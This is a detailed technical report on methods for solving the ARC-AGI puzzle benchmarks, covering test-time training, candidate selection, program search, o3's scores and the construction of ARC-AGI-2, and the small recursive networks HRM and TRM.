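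Training at test time can also do harm. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) used a very small network of 20 million weights on the harder tasks of 2025. It solved 21.7% of the public evaluation tasks with fixed weights and none after ten training steps on each task. They blame overfitting, in which the network learned peculiarities of the few examples and lost what it knew. However, every answer after training counted as a failed output, so the training may have broken the network's ability to write a grid. Combining several views of each puzzle also scored zero, because the network had been trained to read grids in only one way.

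### Choosing among candidate grids

A network that answers a puzzle in sixteen versions may give several different grids, but the rules allow only two guesses. Voting works because wrong answers can differ in many ways, while correct ones match once the program has turned them back to the original orientation. It fails if the network makes the same mistake in most orientations.

Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann, who competed as the ARChitects, found a better way of choosing. As Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) explain in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, a language model can score a grid as well as write one. Given a candidate, it can report the probability of each cell in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole grid. They compute this number for every candidate in every augmented version of the task and multiply the results:

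> score(candidate) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₁₆

Here P₁ is the candidate's probability in the first version, and so on. As an invented example, suppose there are three versions, and candidate A gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 while candidate B gets 0.3 each time. Averaging would favour A, at about 0.40 against 0.30. Multiplying gives A 0.0036 and B 0.027, so B wins. A candidate can therefore lose because of a very low probability in a single version.

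The network's answers differ between versions because it fills in the grid one cell at a time from the top left and can't go back. A cell near the top may depend on something the network would work out only later, and if it gets a cell wrong, it fills in the rest based on that error. Rotating the puzzle changes when the network reaches a given cell. It also turns columns into rows, which should help if the network reads rows better, as GPT-4 did.

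Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They measure how far a set of predicted probabilities lies from the true one by a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The combined prediction is the geometric mean of the separate ones, rescaled by a number Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Its error is then

> error of the combination = average error of the versions + log Z

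Z is at most one, so log Z is at most zero, and it gets lower the more the versions disagree. The combination is therefore at least as good as the average version, but it may not beat the best one, and the correct grid may not be among the two submitted.

To collect candidates, the ARChitects searched through possible grids cell by cell and abandoned any partial grid whose probability fell below 9%. They also cut the network's vocabulary from more than 120,000 symbols to 64, so that it could never merge several digits into one symbol. Their best network had eight billion weights and solved 18.3% of the public evaluation tasks after fine-tuning. Test-time training raised this to 44.5%. Answering sixteen augmented versions of each task raised it to 62.5%, choosing by the product of probabilities raised it to 67.6%, and the search raised it to 71.6%. The correct grid was among the candidates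 for 76.0% of the tasks, so choosing between them lost only 4.4 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them would have given 66.6%.

Changing the weights accounts for 26 points of this rise, and better ways of producing and choosing answers account for 27. The split depends on the order in which the steps are added, since voting also helps more when the network is better. Cole and Osman added voting first, which raised the score by only 8 points, and training then added 26. In both cases the weight updates were essential, but the headline score of a "test-time training" system also reflects a lot of checking that doesn't change the weights.

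The whole procedure cost about two cents per task on a gaming graphics card, and the training took 51 seconds per task. The ARChitects first trained their network only on RE-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that produce unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks but no new rules. They avoided other collections because those might have included near copies of the evaluation tasks. The network also solved 73.3% of ConceptARC with two guesses and the same settings, so they hadn't simply fitted it to one set of puzzles.

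### Writing a program or writing the grid

The systems described so far are all transductive. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues asked whether a network that writes programs would solve the same tasks as a transductive one. They trained two copies of an eight-billion-weight Llama model on the same puzzles. One learned to write a Python program that turns each input into its output (induction), and the other learned to write the output grid directly (transduction).

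The researchers made the practice puzzles from 100 programs, later 160, that they had written by hand. Each program solved one public training task, could generate new inputs for it, and included a comment explaining the idea in English. OpenAI's language models then combined and varied these ideas and wrote code for the new ones. Running that code produced as many input and output grids as needed. The largest collection, which included material from other sources, had 400,000 puzzles.

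At test time the inductive network wrote up to 20,000 programs per task. Li and colleagues ran each program on the demonstrations, discarded any that got one wrong, and took a majority vote among the remaining programs' answers. About 9% of the programs that fit every demonstration still gave the wrong answer on the test input. The transductive network used test-time training and chose among its candidate answers by their probability across augmented versions of the task.

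On the public evaluation set, induction solved 38% of the tasks. Transduction solved 29% with fixed weights and 43% with test-time training and the better method of choosing an answer. Together they solved 56.75%. The combined system used a program's answer if the program reproduced all the demonstrations, and otherwise used the transductive network's grid. This works because when induction fails, usually no program reproduces all the demonstrations, and transduction always gives an answer.

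The two scores add up to 81%, so at most about 24% of the tasks can have been in both sets. Any two networks will solve somewhat different tasks by chance, so Li and colleagues trained several of each kind from different random starting points. Only networks of the same kind solved much the same tasks. Programs did better at counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several steps. Direct prediction did better at judgements that are hard to put into code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. It also did better on ConceptARC, where most tasks involve a single concept.

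Test-time training narrowed this difference. Li and colleagues' transductive network had solved 42.2% of the tasks that their program-writing network solved. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their version of test-time training to the transductive network, the share rose to 73.5%. The programs' strength was precision, so this fits Cole and Osman's suggestion that practice makes a network more exact. It also suggests that the difference between the two methods depends partly on how well the transductive network adapts. The program-writing network still solved some tasks that the retrained one missed, and combining the two raised the score from 53.0% to 61.9%, slightly above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues had measured for the average person.

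Li and colleagues' networks did better than the average person on the 20% of tasks that people find hardest, but worse on the 20% that people find easiest. A rule that is hard for a person to see can be short in Python, and one that is obvious to a person can be awkward to write as code.

Training on 400,000 puzzles also seems at odds with a test of learning from a few examples. Li and colleagues reply that their real training data is the 160 handwritten programs and that the rest is computation. This is fair as an account of the human labour, but the models that generated variations of those programs also drew on their own prior knowledge, and stronger models produced better practice puzzles. Induction, the program-writing half of the system, also depended on heavy computation at test time. A reduced version of the system for the contest, with a few hundred programs per task and no test-time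 training, solved 19% of the private set. Transduction alone solved 18%, and induction alone solved 4%.

### The 2024 contest and frozen weights

Mike Knoop and François Chollet launched ARC Prize in June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. The grand prize required 85% on the private set. By the time ARC Prize (2024) announced the results, 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries and the best score had risen from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved that score but could not win a prize because it chose not to publish its code. Cole and Osman report 58% for the team's final version. The ARChitects came first among the eligible teams with 53.5%, and the next teams scored 40% or less. Li and colleagues won the best paper prize, and Akyürek and colleagues came second.

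Scores on the private set overstated the progress a little, because the brute-force search programs entered in the 2020 contest had together already solved 49 of the set's 100 tasks. The best single program had solved 21, so the 2024 systems were still far better than any one of them.

A separate leaderboard allowed internet access, commercial models and about a thousand times as much computing. Its entrants attempted the semi-private puzzle set, which allows a comparison with fixed-weight models.

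| Solver | Weights during the test | Score | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Trained on each task | 55.5% | Private |
| Jeremy Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fixed, with repeated rounds of attempts | 53.6% | Semi-private |
| The ARChitects | Trained on each task | 53.5% | Private |
| Akyürek and colleagues, with Li and colleagues' networks | Trained on each task, plus programs | 47.5% | Semi-private |
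| Ryan Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | Fixed, with many programs tried | 43% | Semi-private |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, one attempt | Fixed | 18% | Semi-private |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Fixed | 14% | Semi-private |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | Fixed | 5% | Semi-private |

The joint entry by Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% on the public tasks by the organisers' count, 15 points more than on the semi-private ones. They suspect that the hidden tasks differ more from the practice material than the public ones do. They also note that they chose some settings using 80 of the public tasks, and that Llama's original training data might have included public tasks.

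ARC Prize concluded that progress from scaling up language models had stalled, and that three approaches had restarted it: programs guided by a language model, test-time training, and a combination of the two. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers called test-time training the breakthrough of 2024. Many people drew the stronger conclusion that a model with frozen weights can't learn anything new and so can't solve unfamiliar puzzles. Greenblatt had already questioned this in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, quoting a claim that language models fail because they are "basically frozen at inference time".

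Greenblatt's result counts against the stronger lesson. With the same weights, GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly and 43% when he had it write many programs and tested them on the demonstrations. The high-scoring solvers in the table all used the demonstrations to correct an answer before submitting it, by changing weights, testing programs or both. No solver that answered in a single attempt scored above 18%. The others had two guesses, but a second guess alone would hardly close a gap of 25 points or more.

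In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman recalls that two weeks after his leading score on the public leaderboard came out, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model easily beat it.

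## Reasoning models and a harder test, December 2024 to mid-2025

Before o3, the best results from commercial models with fixed weights came from induction. Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Berman had a language model write many short programs for each task, ran them on the demonstration pairs and favoured the ones that reproduced the outputs. The language model replaced icecuber's 142 hand-written functions. Because it could write any Python program, it was not limited to operations that someone had thought of in advance.

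### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes a solver that Greenblatt built in about six days. He gave GPT-4o each task as a picture and in several text formats, one of which marked the cells that changed between input and output. The prompt also contained puzzles he had worked through step by step. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per task. Greenblatt's software ran them all, chose the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o each one's output beside the correct output. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions, and the software submitted the grids produced most often by programs that fit every demonstration pair.

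On 100 public evaluation tasks, this method solved 50% with three guesses and 48% with two. Without the corrections it solved 37%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would take 100,000 programs per task, or 1.5 million with his first, cruder prompt.

His 43% on the semi-private set took 2,048 programs per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At three points per doubling, reaching the 85% required for the grand prize would take 14 more doublings, or about 34 million programs per task. In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues estimated 100 million, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. They concluded that a score alone no longer describes a method, because any search does better with more computing power, and that scores have to come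 with a budget.

Berman tried to use the budget better. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a batch of Python functions, which Berman's software ranked by how many demonstration pairs they reproduced and then by how many cells they got right. The model then wrote the next batch from the best functions, with their errors marked. The process used up to 500 functions and 31 prompts per task.

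Ranking alone can discard a useful function. If thirty functions reproduce pairs 1 and 2 and only one reproduces pair 3, a list of the top ten will leave out the one that handles pair 3. Berman therefore also wrote prompts that combined several functions, including at least one that had solved each pair. On 60 training tasks with 200 model calls each, four rounds of 50 functions solved 45 tasks and a single round of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be luck. But ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) confirms that the method as a whole nearly quadrupled Claude's score on the semi-private set.

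Greenblatt argued that results like these show language models learning from the examples in their prompts. He thinks that solving half the tasks takes at least some learning about each puzzle. Choosing among a few thousand programs can't account for all of that learning, because a few thousand random Python programs would include nothing close to the right one. So GPT-4o must have learned something from the demonstrations before it wrote the programs. The argument is weakest in assuming that the tasks require learning at all. Greenblatt worried that a brute-force search might solve many ARC tasks without any, though he thought this applied much less to his own method.

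### o3 on the 2019 tasks

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. On the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, o1-preview scored only four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it took 4.2 minutes per task, compared with 0.3 for Claude.

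On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, and ARC Prize published its test of a preview version the same day. ARC Prize ran the model in two configurations at OpenAI's request. The figures below come from its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and every row of scores except the last is for the 100 semi-private tasks.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
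| Tokens (pieces of text) for 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per task, as recalculated in 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score, semi-private set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |

A sample is one complete attempt. Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understands the samples as independent runs on the same prompt, with the most common answer chosen. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 per attempt in both configurations, so the more expensive one made more attempts of about the same length. It made 171 times as many and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of attempts. That is roughly half Greenblatt's rate, though o3 started much nearer the ceiling.

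The estimated cost of the run changed several times because the preview model never had a public price. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported $6,677 for the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks, but ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same run. For the semi-private tasks, Mitchell reported $20 per task. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) estimated $200 per task, using the price of another OpenAI model. At that rate the run would have cost $20,000, twice the leaderboard's limit. The $26 in the table uses the later price of o3-pro. Token counts are a steadier measure because they don't depend on what a company charges.

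Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis, called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced it. In his view, an ordinary language model stores many small procedures, then retrieves and applies the one that fits the prompt, so it fails when none fits. He thought o3 could combine stored procedures into a new one by searching among possible chains of thought, perhaps with another model scoring them. In this report's terms, that is test-time adaptation without any change to the weights.

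Chollet was guessing about the search, since OpenAI had disclosed very little. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that o1 and o3 could simply be one language model producing its ordinary output. Chollet also saw two limits. The first was that a chain of thought in English can't be run on the demonstration pairs the way a Python program can, so a model has to check it, and that model may be wrong. The second was that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled.

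He did not think o3 was AGI. Even with high compute it failed about 9% of the public tasks, some of them very easy for people. He thought it might score below 30% on the harder test that ARC Prize was preparing, where a smart person would get over 95%.

### Had it practised, or searched, its way there?

OpenAI told the organisers that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, objected that people don't need hundreds of practice puzzles and that the launch video had not made the training clear. A forum user, in *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, guessed that most of the performance came from this training, reasoning that OpenAI would otherwise have published a score without it.

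Commenters on the post replied that the organisers publish the training set for this purpose and that earlier champions had trained far more heavily on ARC. OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny part of a general model's training. Three hundred tasks is also very few compared with the 400,000 artificial puzzles Li and colleagues had used. The post's writer conceded that "cheated" was too strong but kept a narrower objection, which seems right. The other commercial models on the chart had not had this practice, so the jump from them to o3 reflects better preparation as well as a better model.

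In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of o3 that it had not trained directly on ARC tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41% on the semi-private set at the low setting and 53% at medium, well below the preview's 75.7%. This can't settle how much the practice was worth, because the released o3 was also a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and ran with less computing. It does show that a large part of the score survived without direct training on the puzzles. (Some indirect exposure was likely, since the public tasks had been online for years.)

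In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) of Lab42, the ARCathon's organiser, argue that o3's score came from search. Every ARC rule, they argue, combines a few basic operations from a small, fixed stock, and a solver can test any candidate rule on the demonstration pairs before submitting an answer. Trying huge numbers of combinations will therefore work, given enough computing, and they think o3 did this. Most problems outside ARC don't come with a ready list of operations or an easy way to test an answer in advance.

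The part about o3 is less certain than the rest. According to Chollet, o3 could not run its candidate rules, and six samples per task were enough for it to score 75.7%, while Greenblatt's solver needed thousands of programs to score 43%. But a chain of 56,000 tokens can contain many discarded ideas, and people outside OpenAI could not count them. Mitchell first called the method brute force, then changed this to heuristic search because a trained network chose what to try. She still thought that using more than a thousand samples per puzzle went against the spirit of a test meant to reward efficiency.

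Regardless of how o3 worked, ARC is unusual in that guesses are easy to verify, and a system that relies on verification may not work on problems where nobody can check the guesses. Berman also made this point, although he had good reason to favor program search.

Part of the jump may also have come from grid size. anokas sorted the public tasks by the number of cells in their demonstration grids and found that earlier models did badly above about 512 cells, while o3 coped with up to perhaps 4,096. Most tasks have around 1,000, so a model that can handle that size will solve many more puzzles even if its reasoning has improved only a little. To test the effect of size alone, anokas took 39 tasks that the smaller model o1-mini had solved on its first try and doubled every row and column. The rules stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

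### What was wrong with ARC-AGI-1

By then the organisers no longer trusted the 2019 tasks to distinguish between good solvers. Their main complaint was that too many tasks could be solved by brute-force search, so scores partly measured computing power. The search programs of 2020 had together solved about half of the private set, and by the end of 2024 an ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could solve 81%.

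Another worry was that the same private tasks were used repeatedly, though nobody has shown that any team exploited this. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation set had generally proved easier than the private one, and they had no controlled human results for the hidden tasks that would have allowed a correction. The benchmark also could not measure ability beyond that of able people, who could solve nearly all the tasks without much effort.

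### How the organisers built ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, after more than three years of work. It kept the format of the first version. The benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks of mixed difficulty and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each.

To deal with brute force, the organisers removed every evaluation task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. They wrote new tasks with larger grids, more objects and more ideas per task. Reviewers then compared the tasks and removed the overlap where one program would probably have solved two of them.

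To limit leaks, the organizers split the hidden tasks into a semi-private set and a private set. During the 2025 contest, the leaderboard showed only scores on the semi-private set. Scores on the private set determined the final ranking, and teams saw those scores only after the contest had closed and they had published their code. Entries ran offline for at most 12 hours on about $50 of computing for 240 tasks, or roughly 21 cents a task.

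ARC Prize needed data on people to match the sets, so it tested 407 volunteers in a conference room between November 2024 and May 2025. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task solved. The volunteers made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs and got 62% right. Their scores had no clear relationship with occupation, programming experience or mathematical background, which fits the aim of testing something other than learned skills.

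A task stayed in the pool only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. The organisers then divided the tasks so that people's average accuracy on the three evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point. The sets were much better matched than in 2019, but only in how hard people find them. New tasks went mostly into the hidden sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public. A language model may have been trained on some of those public tasks, so its public score could still be too high.

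The organisers' claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 also follows from the selection rule, which excluded any task that fewer than two people solved. At launch, ARC Prize reported an average human score of 60%. Chollet and colleagues later reported that people succeeded on 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% if every task counts equally. All these figures describe the same kind of volunteer.

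People also needed longer for ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, though Chollet and colleagues measured 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

The last change was that, from March 2025, ARC Prize published a cost per task beside every score, on the grounds that unlimited search could eventually solve any set of puzzles and that intelligence includes finding the answer efficiently. Chollet's 2019 formula counted information but not computing, so the change filled a gap in the definition as well as in the test. Human test-takers cost $17 a task, mainly because they were paid a fee for turning up, and the organisers think $2 to $5 would be closer to the true figure. A drawback of measuring cost in dollars is that it can change tenfold without any change in the work done, as had just happened with o3.

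Mitchell had asked for some of this in December. She wanted limits on cost, or categories based on it, and a larger hidden set, though the hidden set grew only from 100 tasks to 120. She also wanted variations on each task and each concept, to check whether a solver could reuse an idea it had apparently understood, but ARC-AGI-2 has none.

### The tasks that stopped the models

While designing the new tasks, the organisers studied where reasoning models went wrong. The models reliably found the rules when a task had only one or two that applied to the whole grid, as the L-shape task does. They failed when a task required combining rules, and Chollet and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

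Some tasks contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In task e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes in them form a key, and each other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Here is a much smaller invented puzzle of the same type, with "#" for grey, "g" for green and "r" for red:

```
Input          Output

ggg.rrrrr      ggg.rrrrr
g.g.r.r.r      g.g.r.r.r
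ggg.rrrrr      ggg.rrrrr
.........      .........
#####.###      ggggg.rrr
##.##.#.#      gg.gg.r.r
#####.###      ggggg.rrr
......#.#      ......r.r
......###      ......rrr
```

In the key, one hole means green and two holes mean red. The wide grey shape has the same outline as the red rectangle but only one hole, so it turns green. A solver that compares outlines will get both shapes wrong. On the real task, models checked for symmetry, tried reflections and even noticed the elements that connect the shapes, but did not treat the rectangles as a key.

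Other tasks apply several rules at once. In task 898e7135, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. None of these steps is hard alone, but the solver can't tell from the demonstrations that an object belongs in a certain hole until it has realised that objects can change size.

In task cbebaa4b, the solver must place objects one after another, because the position of each depends on the one before. A mistake in one placement makes all the later ones wrong. A solver that gets each placement right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting ten right in a row.

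In the fourth type, the rule depends on context. In task b5ca7ac4, the solver must stack each shape at one side of the grid, and the colour of the shape's outline determines which side. Models could work out that the shapes had to be stacked, but they tended to focus on surface patterns and miss the role of the outline colour.

### First scores

Chollet and colleagues list the following scores on the semi-private sets as of 14 May 2025. The costs come from ARC Prize's posts that spring.

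| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% | $0.41 |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% | $0.25 |
| o4-mini, medium setting | 41.8% | 2.4% | $0.23 |
| icecuber | 17.0% | 1.6% | not given |
| o1-pro, low setting | 23.3% | 0.9% | not given |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% | not given |

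The order of the systems in the ARC-AGI-2 column means almost nothing. Three per cent of 120 tasks is fewer than four, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise. At the launch in March, o3-mini had scored 0.0%. At its high setting, o3 answered only 15 of the 120 tasks, and ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard because the tasks a model finishes first tend to be the easy ones.

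The 3% is the score of the o3 that OpenAI released, so it is fairer to compare it with that model's 53% on ARC-AGI-1 than with the preview's 75.7% or 87.5%. ARC Prize never published a full run of the preview on ARC-AGI-2. Based on ARC-AGI-1 tasks that had carried over into the new test, ARC Prize estimated that the preview would score about 4% with low compute and perhaps 15% to 20% with high compute, at thousands of dollars a task.

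o3's score fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format, while the average person scored about 60% on both with two attempts. The human comparison is rough because the groups and conditions differed. If o3 had learned to work out unfamiliar grid rules in general, it should have kept a good part of its score. More likely, it had become good at finding short rules, which made up most of ARC-AGI-1. Test-time training didn't prevent a similar drop in the ARChitects' system, which fell from 56% to 2.5%.

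The organisers were partly responsible for the size of the fall, however. They removed tasks that simple programs could solve and added types of task on which they had seen reasoning models fail, so the models of early 2025 were bound to do badly. The new grids were also larger, and anokas's enlarged puzzles suggest that size alone would have lowered the models' scores somewhat. Nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes, for instance by giving o3 the new rules on small grids. The low scores did not last. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that even the third-placed entry in that year's contest, a test-time training system from MindsAI, reached 12.64%.

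## Small networks with an embedding for each puzzle in 2025

The ARChitects' 2024 system started from a language model with eight billion weights, pretrained on a vast amount of text. In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with a network of 27 million weights trained on no text. Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, developed this network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). In October, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported 44.6% with a smaller version of the design, with 7 million weights, about a thousandth of the ARChitects' total. Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal built this network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

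HRM and TRM also receive less input when they answer. The ARChitects' network read a task's demonstration pairs together with its test input, whereas HRM and TRM get only the test input and a puzzle embedding, a list of numbers learned for that one puzzle. They have already trained on the demonstrations, and the embedding indicates which rule to apply.

### The L-shape task, step by step

Suppose the L-shape task is one of the tasks to be solved. The procedure, as Wang and colleagues and ARC Prize describe it, runs like this:

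1. The developers collect the demonstration pairs of all 400 public evaluation tasks, which are the tasks they want to solve. They add every pair from the 400 public training tasks and from the 160 tasks of ConceptARC. They leave out the answers to the evaluation tasks' test inputs.
2. A program makes about 1,000 versions of each task by augmentation, which here includes shifting the grids.
3. The program splits each version into single pairs. The L-shape task has two demonstration pairs, so it yields about 2,000 separate training examples.
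4. Each version gets its own identifier, which combines a code for the task with a code for the augmentation. The identifier points to one row in a large table. That row is the puzzle embedding, and it holds 512 numbers. Both pairs of a version share it.
5. In training, the network receives one input grid, padded to 30 by 30 and laid out as a row of 900 cells, with the puzzle embedding in front. It predicts all the cells of the output at once. Gradient descent then adjusts both the network's weights and the embedding to bring the prediction closer to the correct output.
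6. After training, the network receives the test input in each of the 1,000 versions, together with that version's embedding. A vote among the predictions then decides which two grids to submit.

The test input of the L-shape task contains only light-blue cells and background, so it doesn't show that the notches should turn dark blue, or that anything should change. In a version where the program has swapped dark blue for green, the notches must turn green. The network can get this information only from the embedding, so those 512 numbers must encode what the demonstrations would supply in a prompt.

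As in 2024, training on the demonstration pairs doesn't reveal the test answers. But the developers need the test tasks before training starts, and the trained network can't handle a new task because the embedding table has no trained row for it. To test HRM on hidden tasks, ARC Prize had to repeat the whole training with those tasks' demonstration pairs included. Training and answering took a little over nine hours for 100 tasks.

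The embedding table is much larger than the network:

> 960 tasks × 1,000 versions × 512 numbers ≈ 490 million numbers

The usual figures of 27 million and 7 million weights leave out the embedding table, but *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) lists TRM as 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings". Still, calling TRM a network of half a billion weights would be misleading, because each row of the table serves one version of one task and the network uses a single row for each prediction.

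Each version's embedding also gets little training. By McGovern's count, a full TRM run on ARC-AGI-2 makes about 750,000 updates on batches of 768 pairs, spread over 1,280 tasks. That comes to about 450 updates per embedding. Jolicoeur-Martineau uses a learning rate for the embeddings 100 times as high as for the other weights.

### Sixteen passes at one answer

HRM is built from two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with four layers each. Each transformer keeps a working state, which has 512 numbers for every position in the grid. Call the states L and H, for low-level and high-level. The network updates them in turn:

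> L ← low-level transformer (L + H + input), twice
>
> H ← high-level transformer (H + L), once

It runs these two lines twice and then reads an output grid off H. Wang and colleagues call this a segment, and here it will be a pass. The next pass starts from the states that the last one reached, and the network makes up to 16 passes. Counting every layer each time the network uses it gives

> 4 layers × 3 updates × 2 rounds × 16 passes = 384 layers

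After every pass, the program compares the grid with the correct output, adjusts the weights, and continues from the same states. This is called deep supervision. The error from one pass isn't traced back through earlier passes, so the computer doesn't have to keep all 384 layers in memory. Another small output learns to estimate whether the grid is already right, so that training can move on to another example early.

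Wang and colleagues explain the design by analogy with the brain, where some regions work slowly and others fast. The slow module, H, is supposed to plan while the fast one, L, fills in details. After training on Sudoku, H's activity was spread over about three times as many dimensions as L's. They compare this with a ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower regions of the mouse cortex, but concede that the evidence is correlational.

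They also save memory within each pass by calculating the gradient only for the last update of each transformer. The mathematical derivation of this shortcut relies on the states having stopped changing by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM makes only four updates before taking the shortcut, and that the HRM paper's graph shows states still changing after many more.

TRM drops both the brain analogy and the shortcut. Jolicoeur-Martineau reads H as the network's current answer, y, and L as its notes, z. One transformer with two layers updates both:

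```
x = input grid with puzzle embedding
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:  z = network(x, y, z)     revise the notes
        y = network(y, z)                         revise the answer
    in training: compare y with the correct grid, adjust the weights
```

Counting layers as before gives 672. The gradient runs through all seven updates of the last round in each pass. Trained this way, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 56.5% when it used HRM's shortcut. A version with four layers and fewer repeats solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit on so little data, but has no theory of why repeating a small network works better than using a deeper one.

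### Scores on public and hidden tasks

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks in August 2025 and published the results and a series of experiments as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It later retrained TRM from its published code. In the table, the developers' scores are for public evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize's HRM scores are for the semi-private sets.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
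| Weights, without the embedding table | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, developers' score | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's run | 32% at $1.48 a task | 40% at $1.76 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2, developers' score | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's run | 2% at $1.68 a task | 6.2% at $2.10 a task |

Wang and colleagues wrote that HRM substantially surpassed OpenAI's o3-mini on ARC-AGI-1, but they compared HRM's score on public tasks with o3-mini's 34.5% from the official leaderboard, which uses semi-private tasks. On the semi-private tasks HRM scored 32%, slightly below o3-mini. That is still a remarkable result for a network trained for nine hours on nothing but grids. ARC Prize considered the drop from the public score (which it rounds to 41%) on the high side of normal variation, and thought a system overfitted to the public tasks would have fallen to 10% or less.

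The 2% on ARC-AGI-2 corresponds to two or three tasks out of 120. TRM's result there is larger but also uncertain. McGovern retrained the model with almost the same recipe and got 10% on the public tasks, compared with Jolicoeur-Martineau's 7.8%. McGovern attributes the difference, which is fewer than three tasks, to chance in training.

Small networks aren't necessarily cheap to run. HRM cost about six times as much per task as the ARChitects' 2024 entry, but this comparison understates the ARChitects' cost, because HRM's figure includes all its training and theirs leaves out everything done before the contest. *Less is More* won first place in the paper awards that ARC Prize (2025) gave out in December.

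### ARC Prize's experiments on HRM

ARC Prize tested which part of HRM was responsible for its score by changing parts of the system, retraining it, and scoring each version on the public evaluation tasks.

They replaced the two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest, including the repeated passes and the puzzle embeddings. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also does more computing per pass, which may explain some of the gap. The division into a slow and a fast module therefore adds little on ARC. Wang and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage for HRM, but the ordinary transformer in their comparison, which scored only 21%, lacked the repeated passes as well as the modules.

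The passes made a bigger difference. Allowing a second pass in training, which refines the first answer once, added 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Letting the network decide when to stop, instead of always making 16 passes, changed the score by only a few points.

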